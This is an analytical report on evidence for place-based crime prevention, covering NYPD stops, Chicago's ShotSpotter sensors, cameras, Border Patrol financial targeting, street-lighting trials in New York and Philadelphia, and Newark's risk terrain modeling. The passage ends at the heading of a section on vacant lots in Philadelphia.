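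Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch disbanded one of the three kinds of unit in November 2025 and has kept the other two under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Lane (2026) reports in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* that a police spokesperson acknowledged more work was needed. Denerstein has told the units to ensure that at least 90% of their stops, frisks and searches are lawful by the third quarter of 2026 and for the rest of the year.

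### The case for stops in high-crime areas

Defenders of stops argue, as Ratcliffe did about patrols, that police have to go where people are being shot and robbed, which in New York is mostly in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. They say that some people will leave their guns at home if officers there question those who behave suspiciously, and that the racial pattern of stops reflects which places most need protection.

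There is good evidence for sending officers to high-crime areas. Crime fell in the impact zones, and trials elsewhere found benefits from patrols without a stop campaign. The case for having those officers stop large numbers of people is much weaker. The most common kind of stop in the impact zones had no measurable effect on total crime, and officers can be visible without searching anyone.

Defenders also argue that people who expect a search stop carrying guns, so officers in a successful programme would find very few. This is reasonable, and it means the share of stops that uncover a weapon cannot alone show whether stops work. But if fear of a search were preventing much crime, crime should have fallen further where officers made more stops on general suspicion, and MacDonald and colleagues found no such pattern.

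In a 2023 statement to News 12, the mayor's office said shootings had been rising by double digits before the Neighborhood Safety Teams began work in March 2022 and had fallen consistently since. The timing fits a benefit from the teams, but there was no comparison group. Shootings had been unusually high after 2020 and were falling in many other American cities at the time.

In the 2025 sample, lawful stops by the special units led to an arrest 23% of the time, compared with 10% for unlawful stops. This suggests that legal limits don't make officers less effective, as some people worry they do. An arrest is an imperfect measure of success, since the person may be innocent and the search that follows an arrest is usually lawful. A narrower comparison avoids some of this difficulty. When the units stopped people on their own initiative because they suspected a weapon, 21 of 217 lawful frisks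 led to a weapons arrest, compared with 1 of 113 unlawful frisks.

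## Cameras and gunshot sensors placed by crime history

A city can also install cameras or gunshot sensors to monitor a high-crime area without stationing officers there. Covering a whole city is expensive, so police usually start where past records show the most crime.

In camera systems with active monitoring, staff watch the pictures live and can send officers while something is happening. In other systems, nobody may look at the footage until a detective asks for it. Gunshot sensors are microphones. When several pick up a bang, software compares the times and angles at which the sound reached them to work out where it came from. An employee of the sensor company then listens to the recording. If it sounds like gunfire, the company alerts the police, who send a car.

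### Chicago's 12 districts

Chicago was the largest customer of ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's sensor system. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how the network grew. Police tried the sensors in parts of four districts in 2012. In 2018 the city signed a three-year, $33 million contract for 12 of its 22 police districts, an area of about 100 square miles. It adopted the terms of Louisville, Kentucky's existing contract instead of inviting bids.

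The 12 districts are on the South and West sides, where Chicago's shootings are concentrated. But a police district is much larger than a hot spot, so many people covered by the sensors lived on blocks with little or no gunfire.

Each alert went to a district centre where police analysts also worked on crime forecasts. They passed it to the city's emergency dispatchers, who gave it the same priority as a gun crime in progress.

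### What officers found

The inspector general examined all 50,176 alerts that sent police to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021, an average of about 97 alerts a day.

| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Police response | 50,176 |
| Evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 |
| At least one documented stop | 1,056 |
| Stop with a pat-down | 825 |
| Stop with a search | 342 |
| Stop with an arrest | 244 |
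| Stop with a gun recovery | 152 |

Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of alerts with a recorded outcome. The total number of alerts includes thousands that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates, so the share of separate incidents with evidence may be somewhat higher.

The inspector general could match only 2.1% of alerts to a resulting stop, and officers stopped 1,740 people in those cases. The true number is probably higher, because officers often filed stops under a different event number or may not have documented them at all.

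Officers found guns much more often in these stops than in New York's stop-and-frisk program, where they seized a gun in less than 1% of stops. Chicago officers recovered at least one gun after 14% of the alerts that led to a stop, or roughly one for every 11 people stopped. A report of gunfire on a particular block a few minutes earlier seems a better reason to question someone than a "furtive movement" in a high-crime area.

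### Alerts as a reason for suspicion

Some officers also used old alerts to justify new stops. The inspector general found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert, and read a sample of 72. In ten of them, officers who were not responding to a particular alert cited the number of alerts in the area as a reason to stop someone or pat them down.

In one case, a man crossing the street swore at passing officers and gave them the middle finger. The officers noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket and wrote that they believed it might be a gun because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby. They patted him down and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who ran from the police and threw a gun onto a roof.

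If the sample is typical, officers wrote about 190 such reports in 17 months, although an estimate based on 72 reports is very rough. That is few compared with New York's stops, but the officers reasoned the same way as those in the impact zones.

### The company's reply

In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking objects that critics treat every alert without physical evidence as a false alarm. A shooter may pick up the shell casings and leave before the police arrive, and witnesses may refuse to talk. The company regards the alert itself as evidence because it includes a recording, a time and a location. It puts the false alarm rate across all its customers at 0.5%, citing the analytics firm Edgeworth.

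The objection is correct that the 9.1% figure does not measure accuracy, because an officer who finds nothing usually cannot tell whether the noise was a firework or a shot. But for the same reason, a low rate of known errors does not prove that the real rate is low.

But if the 0.5% figure is right, only about 250 of Chicago's alerts would have been false, and real gunfire would have set off some 45,000 others that led to no police record of a gun crime. The sensors would be accurate, but officers would still have found little to act on. In the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021), Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general for public safety, said the study was about "operational value" and not accuracy.

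SoundThinking's better argument is that the sensors help police find victims. According to its own analysis of the same 17 months, they alerted Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. If an ambulance reached even a few of them in time to save their lives, a count of arrests and shell casings would leave out the main benefit. Researchers can check for this benefit, since it should also lead to fewer deaths.

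### Evidence collected and shootings prevented

*Staggered Deployment of Gunshot Detection Technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect as the network expanded between 2012 and 2018. The city added sensors in 11 phases, so the researchers could compare each newly covered district with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places without sensors that resembled the district beforehand. They found no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other serious gun crimes, but police did recover more guns. The study ends before the period that SoundThinking analysed, and it could have missed a small number of saved lives.

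In a controlled study in Kansas City, Missouri, police collected more ballistic evidence, such as shell casings, in the area with gunshot sensors and in the streets around it. They also recovered more guns in those surrounding streets. But the sensors had no effect on fatal or non-fatal shootings, or on robberies and serious assaults with a gun.

Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University who worked on the research in both cities, said the sensors got officers to the scene faster. But police were no more likely to solve shootings in either city, which is disappointing because supporters often stress the technology's value to detectives. The extra casings should have helped if investigators lacked physical evidence, so they may more often have lacked a witness.

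In some cities, residents also reported gunfire less often after sensors were installed. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, which publicizes research in criminology, calls to the police about gunfire fell in Kansas City but not in Chicago. The Chicago inspector general cites a study of St. Louis by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn, which found that such calls fell by about 30%. Residents may have assumed that the police already knew about the gunfire. Fewer calls from residents would strengthen the feedback loop.

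### How the contract ended

Chicago extended its gunshot detection contract in December 2020, eight months before it was due to expire. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned on ending the contract, shut the system down in September 2024. His police superintendent and two thirds of the city council opposed the decision, according to Hecke (2026), *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection ‘pilot’*.

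WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that homicides fell by about 29% across the city in 2025, the first full year without sensors, and by about 32% in the areas that had lost them. Removing the sensors did not cause an obvious rise in killings, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out a small harm. Counts of recorded gunfire would not help here, since removing the sensors lowers them even if the number of shootings stays the same.

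On 3 November 2026, just over 72% of Chicago voters supported bringing back gunshot detection, as Hecke (2026) reports in *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*. The vote was not binding. It was also citywide, so it does not show whether people in the 12 districts, who would live with the sensors, want them.

Two weeks before the vote, Johnson's administration had announced a trial of new sensors in six districts that ShotSpotter had covered, including Englewood and Harrison. The city was still considering bids from nine companies, including SoundThinking, and has since changed its plan for the trial, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. On 18 November the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, as Joanie Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day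 deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

### Public cameras

The evidence for cameras is better. In a 2019 review, Piza and three co-authors combined 40 years of research on closed-circuit television (CCTV) in public places. On average, crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with areas without them. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the reductions were largest in car parks and also significant in residential areas. Cameras worked better when staff watched them actively and when the city combined them with other measures.

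The review found no significant effect on violent crime. One likely reason is that people in a fight aren't thinking about footage, whereas someone breaking into cars has time to notice a camera and go elsewhere. A city that places cameras based on records of shootings may therefore put them where they prevent the least crime. Records of car crime would be a better guide, especially if the city can pay people to watch the screens.

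Active monitoring makes cameras more effective but also more intrusive, because an operator looking for trouble has to decide who looks suspicious, much as an officer on patrol does. An unwatched camera affects few people until a crime happens.

### Living under more sensors

Real cities seldom spread their cameras evenly, unlike the imaginary city that Loi and colleagues describe. They place cameras according to past crime records, so any errors in those records affect which areas are watched.

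People in covered areas then have more contact with the police even if they behave no differently from anyone else. In St. Louis, Mares and Blackburn found that police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after the sensors arrived, with no significant reduction in crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of gunfire and 100 police responses to it a year each, and sensors raise the number in one of them to 180. That neighbourhood will then account for 64% of the gunfire in police files, and a department that divides its patrols according to those files will send the same share of them there.

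Some of the resulting records have nothing to do with guns. In one Chicago case, officers answering an alert for a single shot saw a man walk out from the side of a building. They stopped him, patted him down because of bulges in his pockets, and found an open can of alcohol and what they took to be a crack pipe. They then searched him and arrested him for a small amount of crack cocaine. In a district without sensors, police would probably not have stopped a man carrying the same drugs or recorded a drug offence.

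False alarms affect the same people. Even at SoundThinking's rate, each of the roughly 250 false alerts would have sent armed officers, expecting a gunman, into one of these neighbourhoods. Identification software can add to the harm when police rely on it too heavily. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes a man in Florida who spent 83 days in jail and lost his job and car after an incorrect facial-recognition match.

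There is still a case for uneven placement. Jennifer Doleac and Jillian Carr found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to a 911 call about the noise. Where residents have given up on calling, a sensor can alert the police to shootings they would otherwise miss. The people who face more police encounters would also gain the most if the sensors prevented shootings or saved victims. So far, controlled studies in Chicago and Kansas City have not found that the sensors prevent shootings, and the evidence that they save victims comes mainly from the company's own figures.

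### Drivers chosen by their finances

Police surveillance in 2026 no longer depends on a place's crime history. In *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, Cox (2026) revealed that the US Border Patrol has units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. Their agents study people's financial activity and other data, then pass the names of drivers to local police, who find a reason to stop them. Cox identified one team in Spokane, Washington, and another in Laredo, Texas.

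In May 2026 a Montana highway patrol sergeant stopped Kyle Olson, who was driving from California to Wisconsin, and told him that his licence plate was partly obstructed. Olson works on a licensed cannabis farm and had cannabis products in the car. The officers tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and the authorities later added a charge of possessing drugs with intent to distribute. In a document that Olson received during the case, a Border Patrol agent explained that he had prompted the stop after seeing financial patterns he associated with the drug trade and looking at Olson's criminal history.

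In November 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation, carried by PBS, into the Border Patrol's use of licence plate readers to find drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns. Former officials said the agency had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about the readers.

The agency that runs the Border Patrol declined to tell Cox which financial data it uses or whether it obtains warrants. It may have good reason to keep some methods from smugglers, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how often the teams are right. In Chicago, by contrast, dispatchers numbered each alert, so the inspector general could count those that led to nothing. Olson learned why the police had stopped him only because they charged him with a crime. A driver they searched and released would probably still think the stop was about the licence plate.

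## Brighter street lighting in New York and Philadelphia

Street lights, like cameras, make people easier to see, but they don't record people or alert the police. Cities have lit their streets for safety since antiquity, but nobody tested the effect on crime in a randomized trial until 2016. New York ran that trial in its public housing, where violent crime had stayed high even as it fell in most of the city.

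### The 2016 trial

Police listed 80 of New York's 340 public housing developments, based on their crime rates and on where officers thought more light was needed. In *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2019) paired the 80 by size and rate of outdoor crime at night, then randomly chose one development from each pair to receive temporary light towers. The city lit one development that was not meant to receive towers, so the researchers dropped that pair, which left 39 lit developments.

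There were nearly 400 lighting towers to distribute. Every development chosen for lighting received at least two, and a random draw decided how many more each would get relative to its area. The towers ran from sunset to sunrise for six months, starting in March. Each was powered by diesel and gave off about 600,000 lumens, compared with 5,000 to 35,000 for an ordinary street light.

The researchers counted index crimes, the serious offences that US police count in a standard way. Here these were murder, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft. The working paper contains four quite different estimates:

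| Comparison | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|
| Outdoor night-time crime, lit and unlit developments | 12% (very imprecise) |
| Outdoor night-time crime on site, more and less light | 59% |
| The same, including streets within two blocks | 36% |
| All index crime, indoors and outdoors, day and night | 4% |

### Why the estimates differ

Comparing lit with unlit developments is the most direct use of the random assignment. The 12% reduction has a standard error of 19 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of more than a third to an increase of about a quarter. An average development had only three or four outdoor index crimes at night in six months, too few to reveal a modest change. Some lit developments also received so little extra light that it may have made no difference.

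Chalfin and colleagues had expected this problem, which is why they varied the number of towers. Their main model leaves out the unlit developments and estimates whether crime was lower where the random draw had assigned more light:

log(expected crimes) = α + β × log(towers per block) + other factors

The estimate of β is −0.89, with a standard error of 0.34. When the logarithm of the number of towers rises by one, expected crime falls to exp(−0.89), or 41%, of its previous level, a 59% reduction.

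The working paper calls this the effect of a 100% increase in lighting and treats it as the effect of the programme. But a rise of one in the logarithm means about 2.7 times as many towers. In this model, doubling the towers would reduce crime by 46%. The model also doesn't cover developments without towers, because zero has no logarithm. The 59% is therefore a difference between more and less light, and it estimates the effect of lighting a dark development only if the same relationship holds there.

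The 36% comes from the same model, applied to each development and everything within 550 feet of it. Chalfin and colleagues regard it as a cautious minimum, because any crime that moved to nearby streets still counts. The combined reduction would be smaller than the on-site one even if no crime moved. Before the trial, the lit developments averaged 3.6 outdoor index crimes at night on site and 3.8 nearby, so a 59% fall on site with no change nearby would reduce the total by about 29%. The separate estimate for nearby streets was close to zero, but it was too imprecise to rule out displacement.

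Only about 11% of index crimes in these developments happened outdoors at night, so a 36% reduction in those crimes amounts to a 4% reduction in index crimes overall. An earlier report on the trial, *The Impact of Street Lighting on Crime* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2017), put the outdoor night-time share at 17% and the overall reduction at 7%. It also found signs that some assaults and weapons offences had moved off site.

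Without the second model, the trial would be inconclusive. The researchers' checks support the model. The result changed little when they left out any one development, or the eight with the most light. They also found no clear relationship between crime in each unlit development and the number of towers its partner had received. But the estimate depends on 39 developments with only a few crimes each. CrimeSolutions rates the programme as promising based on this one trial.

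### Three years later

The city had planned to remove the towers after six months. It kept them for at least three more years because residents supported them, according to *Can Deterrence Persist?* (Mitre-Becerril, Tahamont and colleagues, 2022). The researchers learned only in late 2020 that the towers had stayed up, which made an unplanned long-term follow-up possible.

In the model based on the amount of light, outdoor nighttime crime on site was 45% lower over three years, so most of the effect lasted. The simple comparison of lit and unlit developments gave a reduction of about 10%, again with too much uncertainty to rely on. Another version of the model also included the unlit developments, counting them as having zero towers. In that version, each additional tower per block was associated with 19% less crime, or about 30% less at the trial's average of 1.7 towers per block. The 30%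 figure may be the most useful single estimate because it is based on all the developments.

Over the three years, arrests for index crimes were 35% lower and all arrests were 28% lower. The reduction faded with time, but arrests did not rise, whereas they had risen by 53% in New York's impact zones. The lights therefore probably prevented crimes by discouraging people from committing them rather than by helping the police lock more people up.

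The daytime results are harder to interpret. In 2017 the researchers used daytime crime to check their method, since lights that were switched off should have little effect, and they found no reduction. The three-year follow-up, however, found 39% less outdoor crime by day. Mitre-Becerril and colleagues suggest that the large, conspicuous towers may have made people think that someone was watching the area. Some night-time crimes may also have been recorded as daytime ones. Another possibility is that the developments with the most light were becoming safer for some other reason.

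### Costs and benefits

Renting and running the towers cost about $5 million for six months, or $258,000 a year for each development. Chalfin and colleagues valued the crimes prevented at $770,000 a year per development, using surveys of what people would pay to avoid them. If the reduction on site was 12% instead of 59%, the benefit would be about a fifth as large, which is less than the towers cost.

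They expected permanent lights to cost $3 million to $4 million per development, plus $15,000 a year for electricity. They estimated the total cost at $200,000 a year over ten years and concluded that the benefits would be about four times the costs. But $3 million spread over ten years is already $300,000 a year before interest, so a ratio of about two to one seems more realistic over that period. The ratio would be higher if the lights lasted 20 years.

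Ordinary lights may also prevent less crime than the towers did. *High-tech lights at NYCHA projects* (Geberer, 2018) reported on four Brooklyn developments where the city installed permanent LED lights at the beginning of 2017. Crime there was about 3% lower than a year earlier, compared with a 10% fall across Brooklyn's public housing as a whole. The comparison is crude because the city chose these developments for their problems, but it is a reason not to assume that the trial's results apply to all new lights.

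### Philadelphia's citywide replacement

Philadelphia provides better evidence about ordinary street lights. In August 2023 the city began replacing all of its roughly 134,500 lights, most of them dim and yellow, with LEDs that spread light more evenly. Officials called it the city's largest energy conservation project ever and started with high-crime neighbourhoods, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly will replace every streetlight over the next two years*. Crime records thus determined only the order of replacement, so a neighbourhood whose residents seldom reported crimes might wait longer but would still get the new lights.

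John MacDonald, Aaron Chalfin and five colleagues studied the first ten months of Philadelphia's lighting upgrade, when the city replaced 34,374 lights on 13,275 street segments, about a third of the total. Police1's *Can street lights reduce shootings?* summarizes their findings. Outdoor crime at night fell by 15% compared with areas still waiting for new lights. Outdoor gun violence fell by 21%, violent crime by 20% and property crime by 16%. Crime on adjacent streets also fell, by about 3%, so there was no sign that crime had moved there. Vital City's *How to Get It Done*, a guide to street lighting for New York officials, adds that arrests did not rise.

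The new lights were installed in stages, so the researchers divided the city into hexagons a kilometre wide and used difference-in-differences to compare those with new lights to those without. This method accounts for the citywide fall in gun violence, which was 31% during the study. The researchers attribute about a sixth of that fall to the lights.

A staggered rollout does not account for other causes that affected the early and late areas differently, and Philadelphia did not choose the order at random. Suppose shootings were about to fall by 35% in the most violent areas, where they had risen most, and by 20% elsewhere. A violent area that got its lights early would drop from 100 shootings to 65, but researchers would expect 80 based on the rest of the city. They would calculate a 19% reduction even if the lights had no effect.

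The researchers adjusted for earlier trends in each hexagon and for differences between four regions of the city. The timing and location of the reductions are more reassuring, because if violence had simply been returning to normal in the worst areas, it would probably have fallen faster there indoors and by day too. Gun crime fell by 20% at night but by only 4% during the day. Washington Examiner's *City lights and crime* reports that indoor crime fell no faster on the newly lit blocks than elsewhere.

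Streets with new lights can be compared with streets without them only until every street has new lights, so the comparison cannot show whether the effect lasts for years. The Crime and Justice Policy Lab's *An Evaluation of Citywide Street Lighting Upgrades on Gun Violence* sets out a plan for a second phase covering the whole city, which will need another basis for comparison.

Replacing every light will cost $91 million. The first phase covered about a quarter of the lights, or roughly $23 million of that cost, and the researchers valued the crime it prevented at $5.2 million a year. At that rate, the value of the prevented crime would match the cost of the lights in four to five years, even without counting energy savings.

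### Other cities and older doubts

Washington, DC, converted its street lights to LEDs in 2023, mainly to save energy and improve the service. *Illuminating Crime Prevention* (2026) used the staggered rollout to measure the effect on crime and found significantly fewer offences at night. Most of the reduction was in crimes committed for money, and there was some evidence that gun offences also fell. The effect lasted at least a year, and crime did not move to adjacent streets or other times of day. Because the upgrade was not mainly intended to reduce crime, this result is less likely than Philadelphia's to be explained by crime returning to normal levels in the worst areas.

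The effect was less lasting in Newark, where Gimenez-Santana, Tissandier and colleagues studied brighter LED lights in *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced LED Street Lighting on Nighttime Crime* (2025). Violent crime fell by 35% within 200 feet of the lights and did not move elsewhere, but the effect disappeared after six months, according to Vital City. Offenders may at first take new lights as a sign of more policing, then learn that nobody is watching. If so, a study that ended after six months would have overstated the long-term benefit.

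Researchers used to be much more doubtful that street lighting reduces crime. A 1997 report to the US Congress concluded that "we can have very little confidence that improved lighting prevents crime". Most studies at the time dated from the 1970s and compared one lit area with one other area, which was sometimes a poor match. Vital City's *50 Years of Evidence*, a review by Chalfin, cites a 2022 analysis of 21 more credible studies in which crime fell by an average of 14%. Crime also fell after new lights were installed in Mesa, Arizona, but a study in Dallas found no effect on gun offences, perhaps because there were too few offences to detect an effect. Chalfin worked on the New York and Philadelphia studies himself, so much of the strongest modern evidence comes from one circle of researchers.

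British research is more mixed. *Does darkness increase the risk of certain types of crime?* (Uttley, Canwell and colleagues, 2025) notes that in an earlier review, crime fell by day as well as after dark where cities had improved the lighting, so better visibility cannot be the whole explanation. The published plan for the 2025 study, which has the same title, describes research on English and Welsh councils that dimmed lights or switched them off to save energy. That research found no clear link with crime, but only 62 of 174 councils supplied data, perhaps those that expected no harm, and the crime records did not include the time of day.

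Displacement is a bigger risk when a city changes the lights on single streets. One British study found that crime fell by 14% on streets that switched from yellow to white lights but rose by 13% on the streets next to them. In Chicago, Chalfin and two colleagues examined 300,000 street light outages and found that robberies and car thefts increased on nearby streets that were still lit, probably because people avoided the dark ones. Vital City therefore recommends lighting whole neighbourhoods. This conflicts somewhat with using crime maps to pick the worst few blocks, since a city would also have to pay for lights on the quieter streets around them.

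### How light might prevent crime

The simplest explanation is visibility. A robber on a bright street is more likely to face a witness or appear clearly on camera, and a pedestrian can see trouble early enough to cross the road. An American study supports this explanation, finding that robberies fall by 7% when the clocks change and an evening hour becomes light. But light can also help a thief choose a victim or spot a phone on a car seat.

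Light may also bring more people outside, where they can watch the street and act as witnesses. Brian Wade, one of the researchers, told Penn Today that many Philadelphia residents had set themselves a curfew or avoided badly lit blocks. However, having more people outdoors also increases the number of potential victims. If the number of crimes stays the same while twice as many people walk home after dark, each of them is safer, but crime counts would not show that benefit.

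A third possibility is that new lights show that someone cares about a place. One Philadelphia resident said the lights would send a message that "whoever is upgrading the street lights actually cares". This could explain why crime sometimes falls by day too. Residents in the focus groups did not expect lights to solve poverty or failing schools, and one pointed out that shootings happen in daylight.

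Officers continued to patrol the lit areas in these studies, so the results show what lighting adds to policing. None tested what would happen if a city cut patrols to pay for lights.

### Floodlights as surveillance

The New York towers served the police as well as residents. In 2014 the city had placed 150 similar towers in 15 high-crime developments, as police were moving from mass stops to "omnipresence", a strategy of keeping officers constantly visible. Mayor Bill de Blasio said the lights would make the police's job easier. Untapped Cities' *Why are NYPD floodlights illuminating NYC parks and housing developments* (2018) quotes a resident of the Brownsville Houses who said the lights shone into people's rooms and made it hard to sleep. Residents of other developments told Motherboard, a technology site, that the glare and generator noise kept them awake, although others found the lights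 helpful or only a minor nuisance.

In *“Omnipresence” Weaponizes Light*, lighting designers and a campaigner against light pollution argue that the towers make homes look like crime scenes (Loeffler, Osborn and colleagues, 2022). They quote a resident who said young people felt that the police had put the lights there to watch them, without asking the community. They also object that the trial did not separate the effect of the lights from that of the officers who often stood near them. Chalfin and colleagues had adjusted for some police activity, including gang raids, home visits and patrols in stairwells, and the results held. But the floodlights may deter crime partly because people associate them with the police, and adjusting for police activity cannot remove that effect.

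Other residents welcomed the towers. In the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor de Blasio Announces Pioneering Study on How Outdoor Lighting Reduces Crime* (2016), several tenant leaders said people felt safer. One said staff had come out at night to turn the lights away from windows. According to the announcement, residents also helped choose the locations by marking on maps where they wanted light, but police officers made the final choice after seeing the maps.

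In a survey at the end of the first six months, 67% of respondents liked the lights and 13% did not, but only 7.9% of the residents who received the survey replied. Four fifths of respondents in the lit and unlit developments were women, and nearly 40% were over 50. Few were young men, the group most likely to feel that the lights were there to watch them. The support that kept the towers in place may therefore have come mainly from people who had less reason to fear the police.

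The counterfactual test that Loi and colleagues propose may favour lighting a neighbourhood, but it does not justify glaring lights. Better lamps could remove much of the conflict over the towers. Vital City's *What Well-Lit Streets Should Feel Like* reports that the ground beneath a tower was about 250 times as bright as designers recommend for outdoor areas. The average brightness was 34 times that of the darkest spots, when it should be no more than four times. Such contrast makes it harder to see people in the shadows. Several weaker, shielded lamps would light the same ground more evenly and keep the light out of bedrooms. Nobody has tested whether these lamps would prevent as much crime as the towers.

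A city also needs to know where it is dark, which crime records do not show. New York receives more than 18,000 calls a year about faulty street lights, but some neighbourhoods complain far more than others, so relying on calls would repeat the problem of unequal crime reporting. Vital City and its partners instead compared satellite images of the city at night with counts of violent crime in squares 500 metres wide. These squares are too large to identify a dark corner, so officials would still have to walk the streets with residents. In Brownsville, where people had complained about the floodlights, public housing residents recently led a plan that put extra lamps on existing poles to light dark corners, overpasses and places to sit.

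## Repairing places and supporting residents in Newark and Philadelphia

Besides darkness, street features that may attract crime include abandoned houses, overgrown lots and shops where people gather late at night. Risk terrain modeling forecasts crime from such features. Newark, New Jersey, has used it to direct both police officers and help from local organizations. Philadelphia has tested two types of repair that such a model could guide, in trials where the vacant lots and abandoned houses to be fixed were chosen at random.

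### How risk terrain modeling works

The criminologists Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy developed the method at Rutgers University. Caplan, Kennedy and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Terrain Modeling for Spatial Risk Assessment*, demonstrate it with 17,682 burglaries that residents of Chicago reported in 2013. The main steps are:

1. Divide the city into cells about a block long and count the recorded crimes in each.
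2. Map features that might attract crime, such as bars, bus stops and foreclosed homes.
3. Test whether crimes cluster near each feature, or where many such features are close together.
4. Drop the features that do not help to predict crime and give each remaining one a weight.
5. Combine the weights of the features around each cell into a risk score.

In Chicago, the researchers tested 24 features, measuring each at four distances and in two ways, for a total of 192 variables. Some of these will match the crime map by chance, so the software shrinks weak weights towards zero and checks its predictions against data it did not use to set the weights. It kept 15 features. Foreclosed homes had the largest weight. The predicted number of burglaries was about four times as high in cells within two blocks of a foreclosed home.

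The formula for a cell's score is

score = exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each w is the weight of a feature, and each x is 1 if the cell is close to that feature and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model of gun crime gives abandoned houses a weight of 1.10, clusters of bars 0.69 and broken street lights 0.41. These invented weights multiply the expected number of crimes by about 3, 2 and 1.5. A cell close to all three features scores exp(2.20), or about 9, so the model predicts about nine times as much gun crime there as in a cell close to none of them.

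Splitting the risk terrain score into its parts helps identify what to do in this cell. A map of past crime might rank the cell just as high, but it could not be used this way. The cell would score 3 without the abandoned house and 6 with working street lights, so the house looks like the first thing to repair. Closing the bars would also lower the score, but it would hurt their owners and customers.

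The weights show only that crime and a feature occur together. If people abandoned a house because of shootings on the block, repairing it might prevent few shootings. A high score can also sound more alarming than it is. Chicago's riskiest cell scored 168.6 times as high as the safest, but by the model's formula that score means about 2.6 burglaries a year.

Caplan and colleagues point out that police can keep using the model after crime falls, because the features are still on the map. However, the weights come from recorded crime, so unequal reporting can distort them. It can also distort some of the features, such as the broken lights and abandoned cars that the Chicago model located from residents' requests to the city.

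### Police visits to Newark businesses

The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* summarizes a 2015 study in which Newark police used the method against gun violence. The model identified 11 risk factors, including abandoned properties, bars, takeaways, petrol stations and drug arrests. Using drug arrests lets past policing influence the forecast, even though the model is based mainly on physical features.

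The police concentrated on restaurants, takeaways and petrol stations. For about three months, three officers and a lieutenant visited these businesses in the target area every day, spoke to the manager on duty and collected a signature to record the visit.

Kennedy, Caplan and Eric Piza then matched each street segment or intersection in the target area with two elsewhere that had similar modelled risk, earlier crime, earlier police activity, social disadvantage and racial mix. Compared with the same months a year earlier, gun homicides, assaults and robberies fell by 35% in the target area relative to the matched places. Crime also fell slightly nearby.

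Matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured, and three months is a short time. No officers in the study made the same visits to places picked from an ordinary crime map, so the study does not show that risk terrain modeling is a better way to choose places. Two of the three researchers had developed risk terrain modeling.

Even so, the visits placed little burden on passers-by, because the officers mostly talked to managers. *Data-Informed and Place-Based Violent Crime Prevention* describes a similar programme in Kansas City, Missouri, where police and community partners worked on the places that attracted crime. Violent crime fell by more than 22% in a year, and the researchers also found that significantly fewer police actions ended in an arrest or citation.

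### Sharing the maps with residents

Since 2018, the Newark Public Safety Collaborative has given the same kind of analysis to organizations outside the police. Rutgers criminologists run the collaborative, and the police department supplies the raw crime data. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Newark Public Safety Collaborative*, the collaborative brought together 45 community groups, businesses and public agencies, including the police, in its first four years.

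The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Reimagining Justice with Data-Informed Community Engagement* describes meetings that begin with recent crime trends and risk maps. Members then discuss why crime might be clustering in certain places and what each organization could do about it. In one case, the maps showed rising violence around several corner stores. People went there to socialize and buy hot food, but some of the stores attracted fights. The proposed responses included youth activities, better lighting and more fresh produce.

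A study described in Rutgers School of Criminal Justice's *STUDY* (2025) found that crime in Newark clustered around corner stores more than around other kinds of business.

The data also showed that thieves often took cars left running on shopping streets, so local groups put up posters to warn drivers. Car thefts fell by more than 40% over the last three months of the year, according to Rutgers University-Newark's *Newark Public Safety Collaborative Awarded $3 Million Federal Grant*. The announcement does not compare these streets with others, so the fall may have had other causes.

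The collaborative also helped decide which street lights the local power company replaced first. Gimenez-Santana and colleagues evaluated that project, but nobody appears to have published a controlled evaluation of the collaborative as a whole. In 2022 the US Justice Department awarded the collaborative $3 million to develop and test its approach in five neighbourhoods that have about 118,000 residents and half of the city's violent crime.

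Some accounts credit the collaborative with the results of earlier work. *The Data-Informed Community Engagement (DICE) Approach to Public Safety* (Minster, 2024) reports a 35% reduction in gun violence in neighbourhoods that combined risk terrain modeling with community engagement. That figure matches the result of the police visits, which took place before the collaborative existed.

The Rutgers announcement goes further, saying the researchers' work with community groups helped reduce crime in Newark by 40%. But crime was already falling. Route Fifty's *In a City Scarred by Violence, a New Approach to Public Safety* (2022) reports that Newark had 94 homicides in 2016, 72 in 2017 and 51 in 2019, so about half of the drop came before the collaborative began. The police were also making reforms under a settlement with the Justice Department, and street outreach workers were mediating disputes.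 The collaborative may have contributed, but citywide figures cannot show how much.

### Cleaning vacant lots in Philadelphia

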